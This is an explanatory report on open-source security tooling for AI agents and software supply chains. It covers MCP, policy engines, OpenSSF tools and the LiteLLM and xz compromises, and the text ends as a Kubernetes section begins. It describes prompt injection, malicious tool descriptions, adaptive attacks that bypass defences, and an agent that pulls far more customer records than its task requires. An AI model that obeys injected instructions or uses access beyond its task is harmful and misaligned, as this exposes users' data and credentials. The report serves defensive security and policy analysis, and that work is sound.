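# Open-source security tools for AI agents: can they replace regulation or support it?

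## How agent security tools become standards, and what regulation adds

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, with little or no human approval of each step. An agent can book a flight, for example, while a chatbot can only describe the options. Companies use agents to write code, execute trades and manage computer infrastructure. These actions change things outside the agent, so its mistakes do too.

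Much of the software that limits what AI agents can do is open source, so anyone may read, run and change the code for free. Technology companies, foundations and volunteers write it, and in most cases no law requires anyone to install it. People who work on AI policy disagree about how much such software can achieve by itself. It might become the de facto standard for deploying agents simply because most of the market adopts it, as happened with much of the internet's infrastructure. Or it might need to be backed by a statute, a government contract, an auditor or the threat of a lawsuit.

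### How an agent acts, and where it fails

The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding" software, which other writers call a harness, that equips the model with tools. The model only produces text, and the scaffolding turns some of that text into operations on other computers.

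The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open protocol through which agents connect to outside tools and data. A client program runs on the agent's side, and a server program sits in front of the outside system, such as a database or a weather service. As Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes, the client first requests a list of the server's tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema that formally specifies the inputs the tool accepts. If a user wants the weather in New York, the model picks the weather tool from the list and fills in the location, and the client sends that call to the server. The server runs it and returns the text "72°F, partly cloudy", which the client passes to the model to use in choosing its next step. A long task may repeat this loop hundreds of times, and a call that deletes a customer's records uses the same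 kind of message as a call that checks the weather.

Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a tool result, that the agent follows as an instruction. OpenSSF (2026), summarising a panel of security engineers, attributes the weakness to models' inability to natively tell data from instructions. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), of the Technology Policy Institute in Washington, surveyed more than 80 filings that answered NIST's notice and found that the filers agreed that prompt injection was the leading threat. Two think tanks among the filers cited adaptive attacks, which adjust to the defences they meet and got past them more than 90% of the time. A recurring view in the filings is therefore that nobody should count "the model will refuse" as a control.

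Other failures happen without an attacker. Angela McNeal of Thread AI gave the OpenSSF panel the example of an agent that pulls the records of everyone on a family plan to process one claim. The agent had access to all the records and no instruction to stop. Security engineers address this with "least privilege", the rule that a program should have only the access its task requires. Agents make the rule harder to follow because one agent can delegate a task to another and pass on its full authority when the task needs only a small part of it.

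Credentials are another weak point. An agent holds the passwords and keys that let it act in someone's name. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* includes agents leaking these inherited credentials in its summary of the risks. A thief with those keys can bypass the model altogether. Finally, the tool itself may be malicious. A model chooses tools by reading their descriptions, and a dishonest author can hide an instruction in a description or change the tool after a user has come to trust it. The MCP specification therefore requires clients to treat a tool's annotations, which describe its behaviour, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

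Microsoft's *Securing MCP* proposes placing a policy engine between the client's request and the server's execution. This program checks each proposed action against written rules, then allows it, blocks it or sends it for approval. Because the rules are fixed, injected text cannot make the engine ignore one, but an attack made up entirely of permitted actions will still get through. Screening at this point reduces harmful actions without stopping them all. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) cites a research system, ToolSafe, whose step-by-step guardrails cut harmful tool calls by 65% on average under attack and raised completion of ordinary tasks by roughly 10%.

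### The kinds of tool, and who hosts them

A policy engine is one example of runtime control, which is software that checks, limits or records what an agent does while it is running. The Agent Governance Toolkit, which Microsoft released in April 2026, is also runtime control software.

Protocols such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP) set the format in which programs exchange messages, and their specifications can include security duties. The MCP specification states that servers must validate inputs and control access, and that clients should ask users to confirm sensitive operations. But according to the MCP documentation, the protocol itself "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", so a developer who ignores them still gets a working connection.

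Threat lists name attacks and usually recommend defences. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) published a Top 10 for agentic applications in December 2025, with input from more than 100 contributors and a review board that included people from NIST and the European Commission. SAF-MCP, formerly SAFE-MCP, catalogues over 80 techniques for attacking tool-using models. Each technique has an identifier, so a buyer and a supplier can be sure they are discussing the same attack.

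Build-security tools cover what happens before an agent runs. They produce records such as a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the components in a piece of software, and provenance, a verifiable account of where and how it was built. The OpenSSF panel said a typical AI system has more than 3,000 open-source dependencies, and an attacker who tampers with one of them can bypass every runtime check.

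Incident exchanges, the last kind, collect reports of failures so that other organisations can learn from them. In August 2026, members of an industry alliance proposed one called SAFE (Shared AI Findings Exchange), which is unrelated to the similarly named SAF-MCP. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) compares it to NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation.

Four organisations recur in this work. The Linux Foundation is a non-profit that hosts open-source projects and gives competing companies a neutral place to share infrastructure. Two of the others are part of it. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) builds security tools, publishes good practice and trains developers, and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) looks after Kubernetes, which many companies use to run software across large numbers of machines. The fourth, the Open Worldwide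 Application Security Project (OWASP), is a separate non-profit whose volunteers became known for a ranked list of the most common security risks in web applications.

All this work fills a gap that formal standards leave open on purpose. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) cites AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents, which includes the control "prevent unauthorized AI agent actions". The control sets a goal but leaves the mechanism open. Whoever writes the mechanism, today often an open-source developer, therefore decides much of what "unauthorized" means in practice.

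### How a standard forms without law

A de facto standard is a practice that most of a market follows although no law requires it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the clearest example among agent tools. In July 2026 the project reported close to half a billion downloads a month across its main software development kits, the ready-made code from which developers build clients and servers (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Automated systems download these packages repeatedly, so the figure overstates the number of users, though it still points to growing use. CoSAI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, also describes MCP as having established itself within about a year of appearing.

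Tools first spread because their code is free. A team that would need months to design its own connection format can install an existing one in an afternoon, without approval from a purchasing department. Tools then spread further as defaults. When a cloud provider or an agent framework ships with a protocol built in, every customer gets it without having to choose it. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare all announced support for the July release.

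Compatibility does the most to turn a tool into a standard. Each new MCP server makes an MCP client more useful, and each new client makes it more worthwhile to write a server, until a company that prefers another format has nothing to connect to. Buyers add to the pressure by asking suppliers to support what they already use. Netlify, a web-hosting company, said it supported the new version of MCP partly because of what its customers wanted. One chief executive who sells to large enterprises said that MCP had "already become the default" among them. That quote is a testimonial on the project's own blog, but rivals seldom endorse a format they expect to replace.

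Voluntary documents can also spread widely. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026) describes NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary in the United States, as the dominant working instrument of AI governance internationally.

Compatibility gives developers a strong reason to adopt protocols but little reason to adopt most security controls. A developer who rejects MCP loses access to thousands of tools, whereas an agent without a policy engine runs as before, perhaps slightly faster. The harm appears only if something goes wrong, and it may fall on somebody else. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) acknowledges that "optional security tends to go unadopted." The company therefore hooks the toolkit into the extension points of popular agent frameworks, so that developers can add it with a few lines of configuration. This makes adoption easier,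 but it remains optional.

### Four routes to binding force

Lawyers call non-binding norms like these soft law. *Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance*, from the London comparative law institute BIICL, defines it as norms and guidelines that aim to influence behaviour without direct legal enforcement. Soft law can become binding by four main routes.

Purchasing is often the quickest way for a practice to become standard. A large customer writes the practice into its contracts, and suppliers who want the business comply. Governments have particular influence because they buy so much, and Gutierrez (2022) argued in *Procurement as an AI Governance Change Agent* that they can use purchasing to spread good soft law well beyond their own offices. The legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells disagrees. In *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence* (2023) and the related book project, he concludes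 that procurement is the wrong regulatory actor and lacks good tools for regulating digital technology by contract. A government's purchasing conditions also don't apply to companies that never sell to it.

When someone sues for negligence after being harmed, the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and it can compare the defendant's conduct with widely used practice. That practice does not bind the court, but a deployer who skipped a free and well-known safeguard would need to explain why. Legislatures can make the link between practice and liability explicit through a safe harbour, which reduces or removes liability for those who followed a named practice.

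In an audit, an outside firm checks a company against a list of controls and issues a report or certificate as evidence, which customers, insurers and regulators may then ask to see. A working paper summarised on Oxford Law Blogs (2026) discusses such "AI-gatekeepers", including established auditors and law firms, that help companies validate their compliance with AI rules. It rejects strict liability for these gatekeepers in favour of transparency and governance duties, so they would face fairly light consequences for a bad check.

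The most direct way for a tool to become a standard is through citation in law. When a statute or regulator names a standard, following it becomes a duty or a recognised way to meet one. The European Union does this formally through harmonised standards, which give products that follow them a legal presumption of meeting the matching EU requirements. European standards bodies write these documents, so an open-source project cannot simply turn its own code into a harmonised standard. The law still leaves room for such code. For example, the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems and intervene, but *Regulating the Machine Contributor* points out that the Act does not define what separates meaningful oversight from rubber-stamping.

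The routes reinforce one another. Wallsten and Oh Lam observe that voluntary frameworks "rarely stay voluntary in effect". They expect any NIST standard for agents to become the benchmark for reasonable diligence in negligence cases and to appear in federal procurement and insurers' underwriting criteria. Their forecast concerns documents from a government agency, which carry more weight with a judge than a code repository does.

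### Substitute or complement

Researchers on labour standards have argued for decades about whether corporate codes of conduct can replace regulation or support it. Esbenshade (2018), in *A Review of Private Regulation*, surveyed research on codes and factory monitoring in the clothing industry and concluded that they certainly cannot substitute for state enforcement or workers' own organising. Locke, Rissing and Pal (2013), in *Complements or Substitutes*, studied suppliers to the electronics firm Hewlett-Packard, using its audit records and fieldwork at a matched pair of plants in Mexico and the Czech Republic. An earlier version, Locke, Rissing and Pal (2012), reports that private and public rules sometimes complemented and sometimes replaced each other, depending on the country and the issue. Software has an advantage over a factory code because it can block a forbidden action rather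 than just prohibit it, but someone still has to switch it on.

The Hewlett-Packard result suggests asking, for each function separately, whether a tool replaces regulation or supports it. A tool is a substitute if it performs the function across the market, including for reluctant deployers, with no public rule behind it. It is a complement if it performs the function only under pressure from a public rule, a government contract or a court, or if the rule would be unworkable without the tool. Private contracts and private audits count as substitutes because they bind without the state, but a tool that depends on them does not show that code alone is enough.

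The test of whether a tool replaces regulation or supports it is how adoption changed when legal requirements took effect. If most of the market had already adopted the tool, there is a good case that it can substitute for regulation; if adoption jumped afterwards, the tool complemented regulation. This test is less clear when companies install a tool because they expect a law, since they are already responding to that law. Microsoft, for example, cited approaching deadlines under the EU's AI Act and Colorado's AI law when it announced its toolkit.

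The test covers two precedents from ordinary software, three efforts built for agents, and four legal or commercial routes, and compares them on five questions.

1. Who writes the requirement? It may be a vendor, a foundation's committee, an agency or a legislature. With a policy engine the answer often splits, because the vendor writes the engine and each deployer writes the rules. Rubinlake's *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a consultancy's assessment, expects most teams to feel the cost in owning those rules more than in running the engine.
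2. What reaches those who would not volunteer? Careful companies would probably have taken precautions anyway, so the answer has to identify a force that acts on careless ones.
3. Who checks? A deployer can grade itself, a customer can ask for proof, an auditor can inspect for a fee, or a public authority can investigate with legal powers.
4. Who pays when harm occurs? The hard case is a third party, someone who never chose the agent and has no contract with anyone who did.
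5. Who maintains the tool? Attacks change, and so does the software under attack. MCP's July 2026 release abolished the session mechanism on which earlier servers relied, and any law that had cited the old version would have needed amending.

### The opposing positions

Tool builders point first to speed. OWASP published its list of agent risks a month before NIST began asking the public what those risks were. They also argue that although a statute can demand human oversight, only code can stop a particular call in the fraction of a millisecond before it runs. Their third argument is that open tools can be inspected. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* asks for every layer of an agent, from the model to enforcement and recovery, to be open to testing and audit, so that defenders don't have to rely on a vendor's claims. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models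 and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) urges policymakers to meet demonstrated harms with targeted measures and to avoid sweeping restrictions on open methods.

That is an argument against restricting openness, not a claim that tools make law unnecessary. The foundation says that openness alone does not guarantee trust. Trade associations come closer to claiming that tools can replace law. Several of them, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), pressed NIST to keep its guidance voluntary. In its filing, CCIA (2026) calls a regulatory environment that supports innovation essential to US leadership in AI. In NIST's own digest of the comments, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) list the roles that commenters saw for government, among them implementation guidance, help with sharing information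 and promoting standards. None of these three would compel anyone to act, which is perhaps unsurprising given how many of the comments came from companies and their associations.

Critics' first concern is who controls the tools. An open licence lets anyone copy the code, but the company that employs the maintainers decides what goes into the next version. Microsoft released its toolkit under its own name and said it hoped to move the project to a foundation. According to Techzine, Nvidia stepped back from the alliance behind SAFE so that no single vendor would steer it. Wallsten and Oh Lam see a subtler risk, that the firm whose design becomes the standard gains a lasting advantage over every firm that must then build to it. They add that the market is currently too fragmented for any one company to capture the rules.

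The second complaint is that voluntary tools don't reach the people who most need them. Microsoft's remark about optional security supports this complaint as well as Microsoft's own position. Sanchez-Graells, writing about public bodies that adopt digital technology, wants mandatory requirements and an independent authority to enforce them.

The remaining objection is that the SAFE proposal does nothing for people hurt by an incident. It promises learning "rather than focusing on blame or enforcement", which may well persuade companies to report. But a patient whose records an agent leaks has no contract with the developers of the agent's security software, and the MIT licence on Microsoft's toolkit, like most open-source licences, disclaims the developers' liability. Unless the deployer chooses to pay, the patient has to go to court for compensation.

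## Software supply-chain tools from the Open Source Security Foundation

A policy engine is a downloaded package, so attackers can tamper with it too. A program's supply chain consists of the developers, build machines and download sites that produce and distribute it. OpenSSF's tools for protecting that chain predate today's AI agents, so researchers have had time to measure who adopted them, and attackers to find ways to bypass them.

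### From Heartbleed to OpenSSF

In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that encrypted much of the web's traffic but had hardly any paid staff. The Linux Foundation responded with the Core Infrastructure Initiative, through which technology companies paid for work on neglected projects. In August 2020 the foundation combined that initiative with a security coalition that GitHub had started to form the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). Google, IBM, JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft and Red Hat were among the first members.

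In December 2020, soon after OpenSSF was founded, investigators found that attackers had broken into the build system of SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software. SolarWinds had compiled the attackers' code into its product, signed it and shipped it to about 18,000 customers, including US government departments. A year later, a flaw in Log4j, a logging library maintained by volunteers, forced companies to search their own systems for copies they did not know they had. In May 2022, OpenSSF presented a plan in Washington that would have cost roughly $150 million over two years, and companies pledged about $30 million towards it.

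OpenSSF's working groups write their specifications in public and anyone may join, though member companies employ many of the writers. The specifications are voluntary unless a registry, customer or government requires them.

### What each tool does

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how well a producer can show how it built its software. Google published the first version in 2021, drawing on its internal practice. The central record is provenance, a file that identifies the finished package by its cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the package changes) and names the system that built it and the source code that went in. Each higher build level makes that record harder to fake.

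| Build level | What the producer does | What it makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Publishes provenance, which may be unsigned | Honest mistakes, such as releasing from the wrong branch |
| 2 | Builds on a hosted platform that signs the provenance itself | Altering the package after the build |
| 3 | Uses a platform that isolates builds from each other and keeps its signing key away from the developer's own build steps | Tampering during the build |

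Even level 3 provenance protects users only if someone checks that the package's hash matches the provenance, that a trusted builder signed the provenance, and that the source is the expected repository. The build levels also don't measure whether the code is safe. Malware can reach level 3 if a maintainer commits it to the right repository and builds it on the right platform. This is partly why version 1.2 of the specification added a separate track for how a project controls changes to its source.

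Signatures are an older idea, and maintainers have long found them a nuisance. Under the traditional method a maintainer guards a private key for years, and users have to find the matching public key and decide whether to believe in it. Sigstore, which Google, Red Hat and Purdue University started and OpenSSF now hosts, replaces the long-lived key with a short procedure:

1. The signing program, Cosign, creates a fresh pair of keys.
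2. The maintainer, or an automated build, proves its identity through an existing login such as a GitHub account.
3. A certificate authority called Fulcio issues a certificate that ties the public key to that identity for about ten minutes.
4. Cosign signs the package's hash and enters the signature in Rekor, a public log.
5. Cosign discards the private key.

A user later checks that the signature matches the package, that the identity is the right one, and that the log entry was made during the short time the certificate was valid. Rekor arranges its entries in a tree of hashes, where each level summarises the one below. Its operator therefore cannot rewrite an old entry without changing the hash at the top, which outsiders can keep and compare. Maintainers can also watch the log for signatures that someone else made in their name. A valid signature proves only that a certain identity signed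 a certain file, so anyone who has taken over that identity can also produce one.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the name, version and supplier of each component in a piece of software, usually in the SPDX or CycloneDX format, and often records which component pulled in which. SBOMs would have helped with the Log4j vulnerability, because a company with current ones could have searched them in minutes to find which of its software included Log4j. Many suppliers first produced SBOMs because customers asked for them, and US federal purchasing rules added to that demand after the SolarWinds attack. An SBOM does not block anything, and it lists a malicious package under its ordinary name.

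Scorecard looks at a project's habits. OpenSSF launched it in November 2020, as *OpenSSF Scorecard* (2022) recounts, to spare people the labour of judging packages by hand. The program reads a project's GitHub repository and runs 18 automated checks, for example whether anyone reviews code before it goes in, whether the main branch has protection, and whether somebody still maintains the project. Each check $i$ yields a score $s_i$ from 0 to 10 and carries a weight $w_i$ of 10, 7.5, 5 or 2.5 according to its risk. The overall score is the weighted average:

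$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

If Scorecard's weighted average covered only two checks, a 10 on a critical check (weight 10) and a 0 on a medium one (weight 5) would give 100/15, or about 6.7. When Scorecard cannot find conclusive evidence for a check, it records −1 and leaves that check out of the average. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (2022) explains that this avoids penalizing the project for the tool's own failure. Leaving checks out also means that two projects with the same overall score may have passed different sets of checks.

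The newest of the tools extends signing to AI models. A model consists largely of numbers, which a reader cannot inspect for tampering as a programmer might inspect source code. OpenSSF's *AI/ML Security Working Group* describes Model Signing v1.0, released in 2025, as a specification for cryptographically signing and verifying models. The signing program hashes every file in the model, writes the hashes into a manifest and signs the manifest. Before loading the model, a deployer can then confirm that nobody has swapped or edited a file since it was signed. Signing does not protect against a developer who trains a model on poisoned data and then signs it.

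### Who signs, and why

Few maintainers signed their software voluntarily. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) cites a 2016 count in which about 4% of projects on PyPI, the main download site for Python packages, listed a signature. A 2023 count found that 0.5% of PyPI packages, and 0.1% of those on npm, the JavaScript equivalent, published signed releases on GitHub. The two counts measured different things, so they don't show a decline. Nobody could verify many of the existing signatures because the public keys were missing.

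The study then measured signing on PyPI, Docker Hub, the model-sharing site Hugging Face and Maven Central, which distributes Java packages. Maven Central refuses unsigned uploads, and nearly all its packages were signed. On the other three, the signed share was at most a couple of per cent. The researchers also ran a quasi-experiment, comparing signing before and after the arrival of new registry rules, tools and standards, and before and after well-publicised attacks. Registry rules affected how much was signed, dedicated tools improved the quality of signatures, and news of attacks had little effect. Maintainers who started signing tended to continue.

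Maven Central, a privately run service, required publishers to sign their packages, and its rule reached careless publishers as well as careful ones without a law behind it. Publishers on PyPI could use the same kind of signature, but most didn't. Maven Central's publishers signed because the service required it, which bears directly on whether voluntary tools can replace law.

Making signing the default has since raised adoption more than urging publishers to sign did. In late 2024 PyPI introduced attestations, signed statements built on Sigstore that tie a package to the automated workflow that published it. PyPI's standard publishing tool for GitHub now produces them by default, and about 17% of uploads in 2025 had one, according to PyPI's review of that year. That is a large rise from the earlier figures, but it doesn't show how many users check the attestations.

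PyPI has made other security measures mandatory for maintainers. It has required two-factor authentication for publishing since the start of 2024, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). In July 2026, it began rejecting new files on releases more than 14 days old, according to an announcement quoted by Willison (2026). This rule is meant to stop an attacker with a stolen password from poisoning a version that people have trusted for years.

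SLSA requires more of a project than signing does, and developers have complained as a result. Tamanna and colleagues (2024) studied 1,523 discussion threads from 233 GitHub repositories in *Analyzing Challenges in Deployment of the SLSA Framework for Software Supply Chain Security*. The recurring problems were complicated implementation, unclear communication, limited feasibility and doubt about whether SLSA was relevant to the project. The sample probably understates indifference, because people who post about SLSA already know of it. Kalu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experienced practitioners at 13 organisations for *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security*. They found technical, organisational and human obstacles to signing, and the practitioners disagreed about how much signing mattered. The sample is too small to show how common these obstacles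 are.

### Whether a better score means safer software

Scorecard is the only one of these tools that researchers have tested against outcomes at scale, and the results conflict. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* used statistical models to predict from Scorecard results how many vulnerabilities outsiders had reported in npm and PyPI packages. The most informative checks were code review, branch protection, active maintenance and a published security policy. But the models explained only 9% to 12% of the variation, and packages with higher overall scores had more reported vulnerabilities.

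Packages with good security habits may have more reported flaws because more people look for and report them, not because the habits cause flaws. Popular packages attract both people looking for bugs and contributors who set up code review. A security policy tells people who find flaws where to report them. An abandoned package may have a clean record because nobody has looked at it.

*Assumptions to Evidence* (2025) re-examined the question with about 145,000 npm packages and more outcomes, including how long projects took to update vulnerable dependencies. Higher scores were associated with roughly five fewer open vulnerabilities and with fixes that arrived months sooner. The researchers added a causal analysis to the usual regression. It adjusts for the project characteristics they could measure, but not for others, such as having a conscientious maintainer who would have fixed bugs quickly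 with or without Scorecard.

A stronger test would follow similar packages before and after a registry imposed a practice on only some of them. Both studies count ordinary vulnerabilities, which are mistakes in code, but most of OpenSSF's tools, including signing and provenance, guard against deliberate tampering. Tampering is rare enough that a package can go unsigned for years without harm, so individual attacks are more informative about it than averages.

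### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source library and gateway that lets a program call more than a hundred language models through one interface. Agent frameworks and MCP servers often install it as a dependency, so a team may be running it without having chosen it.

The attack started in Trivy, a free security scanner from Aqua Security that searches software for known vulnerabilities. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) dates the first break-in to late February, when attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's GitHub automation and took a privileged access token. The Trivy team disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced some, but not all, of its credentials. On 19 March the attackers used the remaining credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy and redirect 76 of the 77 version tags on its GitHub plug-in. A tag is a movable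 label, so pipelines set to use an old, trusted release received new code. The malware copied passwords and keys before running the real scan, so anyone watching saw the usual output.

LiteLLM ran Trivy as part of its release process. In *Security Townhall Updates*, the company's own account, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) trace the theft to a combination of three weaknesses. The pipeline installed Trivy without specifying a version, the scan shared an environment with the other steps, and that environment held long-lived passwords for publishing to PyPI. On 24 March the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), initial evidence suggested that they bypassed the official build and sent the files straight to PyPI. The packages collected cloud credentials, SSH keys and database passwords and sent them to a domain that looked like one of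 LiteLLM's.

LiteLLM estimated that the exposure lasted about 40 minutes. PyPI, which hosts the package, put it at 2 hours 32 minutes. The first user report came after 1 hour 19 minutes, and most of the remaining time passed before the quarantine. The malicious versions were downloaded more than 119,000 times during the exposure, or roughly 780 times a minute. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installs a minute, and PyPI concluded that 40–50% of them fetch whatever version is newest. Users of the official Docker image were unaffected because it pinned its dependencies to exact versions.

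With OpenSSF's tools, a user who required provenance or a signature from LiteLLM's build system would have rejected both packages, because the attackers had a PyPI password but did not go through that system. However, LiteLLM did not yet publish its Python packages with these attestations, so a missing one would have looked normal, and pip, the standard installer, did not check for attestations by default. LiteLLM moved to PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which replace stored passwords with short-lived tokens, only after the attack.

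Comparing the package with the public source would also have exposed the malware. Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* stresses that the code on GitHub was clean. Anyone who reviewed that code and assumed the PyPI package matched it was wrong. The post adds that the attack might have gone unnoticed for days or weeks if the malware had not contained a bug.

Scorecard might have given a warning, since one of its checks looks for unpinned dependencies in the build. But LiteLLM ran its pipeline on CircleCI, and that check focuses on GitHub workflows, scripts and Docker files, so it could easily have missed the line that left the scanner unpinned. An SBOM would not have blocked the malicious packages, but it would have helped a company find out which of its machines had installed them. Model signing would not have helped because the attack did not tamper with a model. SLSA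 level 3 would have kept the build platform's signing key away from the poisoned scanner, but it does not prevent a developer from leaving a PyPI password where the scanner can read it.

The defence that took the least effort was a "cooldown", which PyPI recommends and which is not one of OpenSSF's tools. This setting makes the installer ignore any release less than, say, three days old. Nobody using it would have installed either package. A cooldown works only if somebody else checks new releases in the meantime, and PyPI relies on security researchers in its community to scan them and report problems. A cooldown also delays urgent fixes unless the user makes an exception for them.

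### LiteLLM again, October 2026

After March, LiteLLM adopted much of what a security adviser would have recommended. It separated the stages of its pipeline, tightened its release controls and began signing its Docker images with Cosign. But LiteLLM (2026) reports that on 21 October its own pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious release, version 1.107.0.

Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the attack to a file that someone at LiteLLM put in a public repository in May. The file contained the master key to an experimental system for running coding agents. LiteLLM noticed, removed the file and listed the key for cancellation, but failed to cancel it. In October an attacker used the key to enter the agent system, which held a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation. The agents only needed to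 propose code changes, but the token had none of the limits that least privilege would have set. From there the attacker collected tokens belonging to two engineers.

The release controls initially blocked the attacker, who proposed a change that would make the release program fetch its code from a different repository and could not get it approved. The attacker then used the owner's token to disable the restriction and push the change anyway. Publishing normally required approval from an account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed that rule the same week to speed up releases, so any two engineers could approve one, and the attacker had two engineers' tokens. Jensen and Wang concede that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule in any case.

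A signature check would have passed this release, since the project's own pipeline had signed it. A provenance record that named only the build workflow would not have revealed the problem either, because the workflow was genuine. If the record also named the repository from which the workflow had fetched the code, an attentive user could have seen that the repository was not LiteLLM's. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, compared the package with the public source and found a folder and a line of configuration that appear in no public commit. But five files differed from the source, and four of the differences also occur in LiteLLM's legitimate releases. An automatic comparison would have flagged those releases too, and people soon learn to ignore false alarms.

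In November LiteLLM switched to Sigstore's keyless signing, so there is no stored signing key to steal. This would not by itself stop an attacker who controls the signing workflow, because Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, would still issue that workflow a valid certificate.

The package stayed on PyPI for about two hours, and the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Within hours, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon credentials could access. Wiz identified this as "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI services on someone else's account and the account holder gets the bill. LiteLLM advised affected users to change every password and key the infected computer could reach. Users have to do that work themselves, and the MIT licence on the open-source code disclaims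 liability to them. In the only public enforcement so far, Australian police have charged two men over the campaign behind the March attack.

### Maintainers' time

Both LiteLLM attacks relied on a stolen key, but the 2024 attack on xz did not need one because the project had given the attacker permission to publish releases. Lasse Collin maintained xz, a compression tool found in most Linux systems, largely alone and in his spare time. From 2021, an account in the name of Jia Tan sent in useful patches. Other accounts, probably part of the same scheme, complained that Collin was slow and pressed for a second maintainer, and Jia Tan was given the role. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a hidden backdoor that could have given its author control of servers through their remote-login software. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it a month later after noticing that logins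 took about half a second too long. Most stable versions of Linux had not yet adopted the backdoored version.

Jia Tan, who planted the xz backdoor, was a real maintainer, so the signatures on the releases were valid. Part of the attack was only in the release archive, and comparing the archive with the public repository could have revealed it. The rest was in the repository, disguised as test data. Scorecard would have marked xz down for lack of code review, but it does the same to many one-person projects whose authors are honest. The project needed a second trustworthy person with time to review the code, which a specification can't provide.

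Alpha-Omega, a fund linked to OpenSSF that Microsoft and Google started in 2022, pays for the posts of Mike Fiedler and Seth Larson, the two security engineers who handled the March incident at PyPI. PyPI gets 700 to 800 new projects a day, which gives some idea of their workload, and its incident report ends with an appeal for donations. The same few technology companies thus pay for much of the tooling and for some of the people who respond when it fails. These companies benefit from both, but they have no obligation to keep paying.

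AI has made software flaws much easier to find. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source groups access to its Mythos model to search important software for vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in one academic benchmark at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. By October the company had more than 29,000 candidate flaws from its own scans but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand, and it named human checking as the bottleneck.

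Repair is even slower. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked fixed in Anthropic's public ledger in November. That is about 4% of the 5,087 flaws the ledger marked as disclosed, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). Since September, the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes (VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026).

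VulnCheck's headline overreaches, though. It compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings, but Anthropic had never passed most of those on to maintainers, who therefore could not have fixed them. EconoTimes reports that outside reviewers judged 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they examined to be valid, so the findings do not appear to be junk. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of the dispute, finds that only part of the criticism holds, and points out that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Those companies have security staff, but the publicly visible backlog belongs to the open-source projects, many of which have none.

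To ease its bottleneck, Anthropic offers OSS Scanner, a free service that scans the code of projects that sign up. VulnCheck objects that this shifts the checking to maintainers. It cites curl, a widely used data-transfer program, whose developers had to read all 34 published reports and rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities. OpenSSF has also taken up the problem. The Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Welcomes New Members and Expands AI Security Resources* (2026) announces a guide to finding and fixing flaws with AI, and notes that rules such as the EU's Cyber Resilience Act are shortening the time allowed for reporting them. The guide may save a maintainer some hours per report, but thousands of reports are arriving.

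## Kubernetes and its conformance programme

Maven Central could make publishers sign their packages because they needed its registry. The Kubernetes project instead controls a name that companies want, and it lets vendors put that name on their products only if the products pass a public test.

### What Kubernetes does and how it spread

A large web service consists of many programs running on many machines. Developers package each program in a container with the libraries it needs, so that it runs the same way on any suitable server. Kubernetes chooses a machine for each container, restarts containers that crash and adds copies when traffic rises. Operators describe the result they want (say, five copies of a payment service) in a file called a manifest, and Kubernetes keeps comparing the manifest with what is running and corrects any difference. The machines it controls form a cluster.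 The smallest unit it starts on a machine is a pod, which holds one or more containers.

Containers on the same machine normally share the core of its operating system, the kernel. A container with too many privileges can therefore take over the machine and everything else on it, which is why much of Kubernetes security concerns what a pod is allowed to do.

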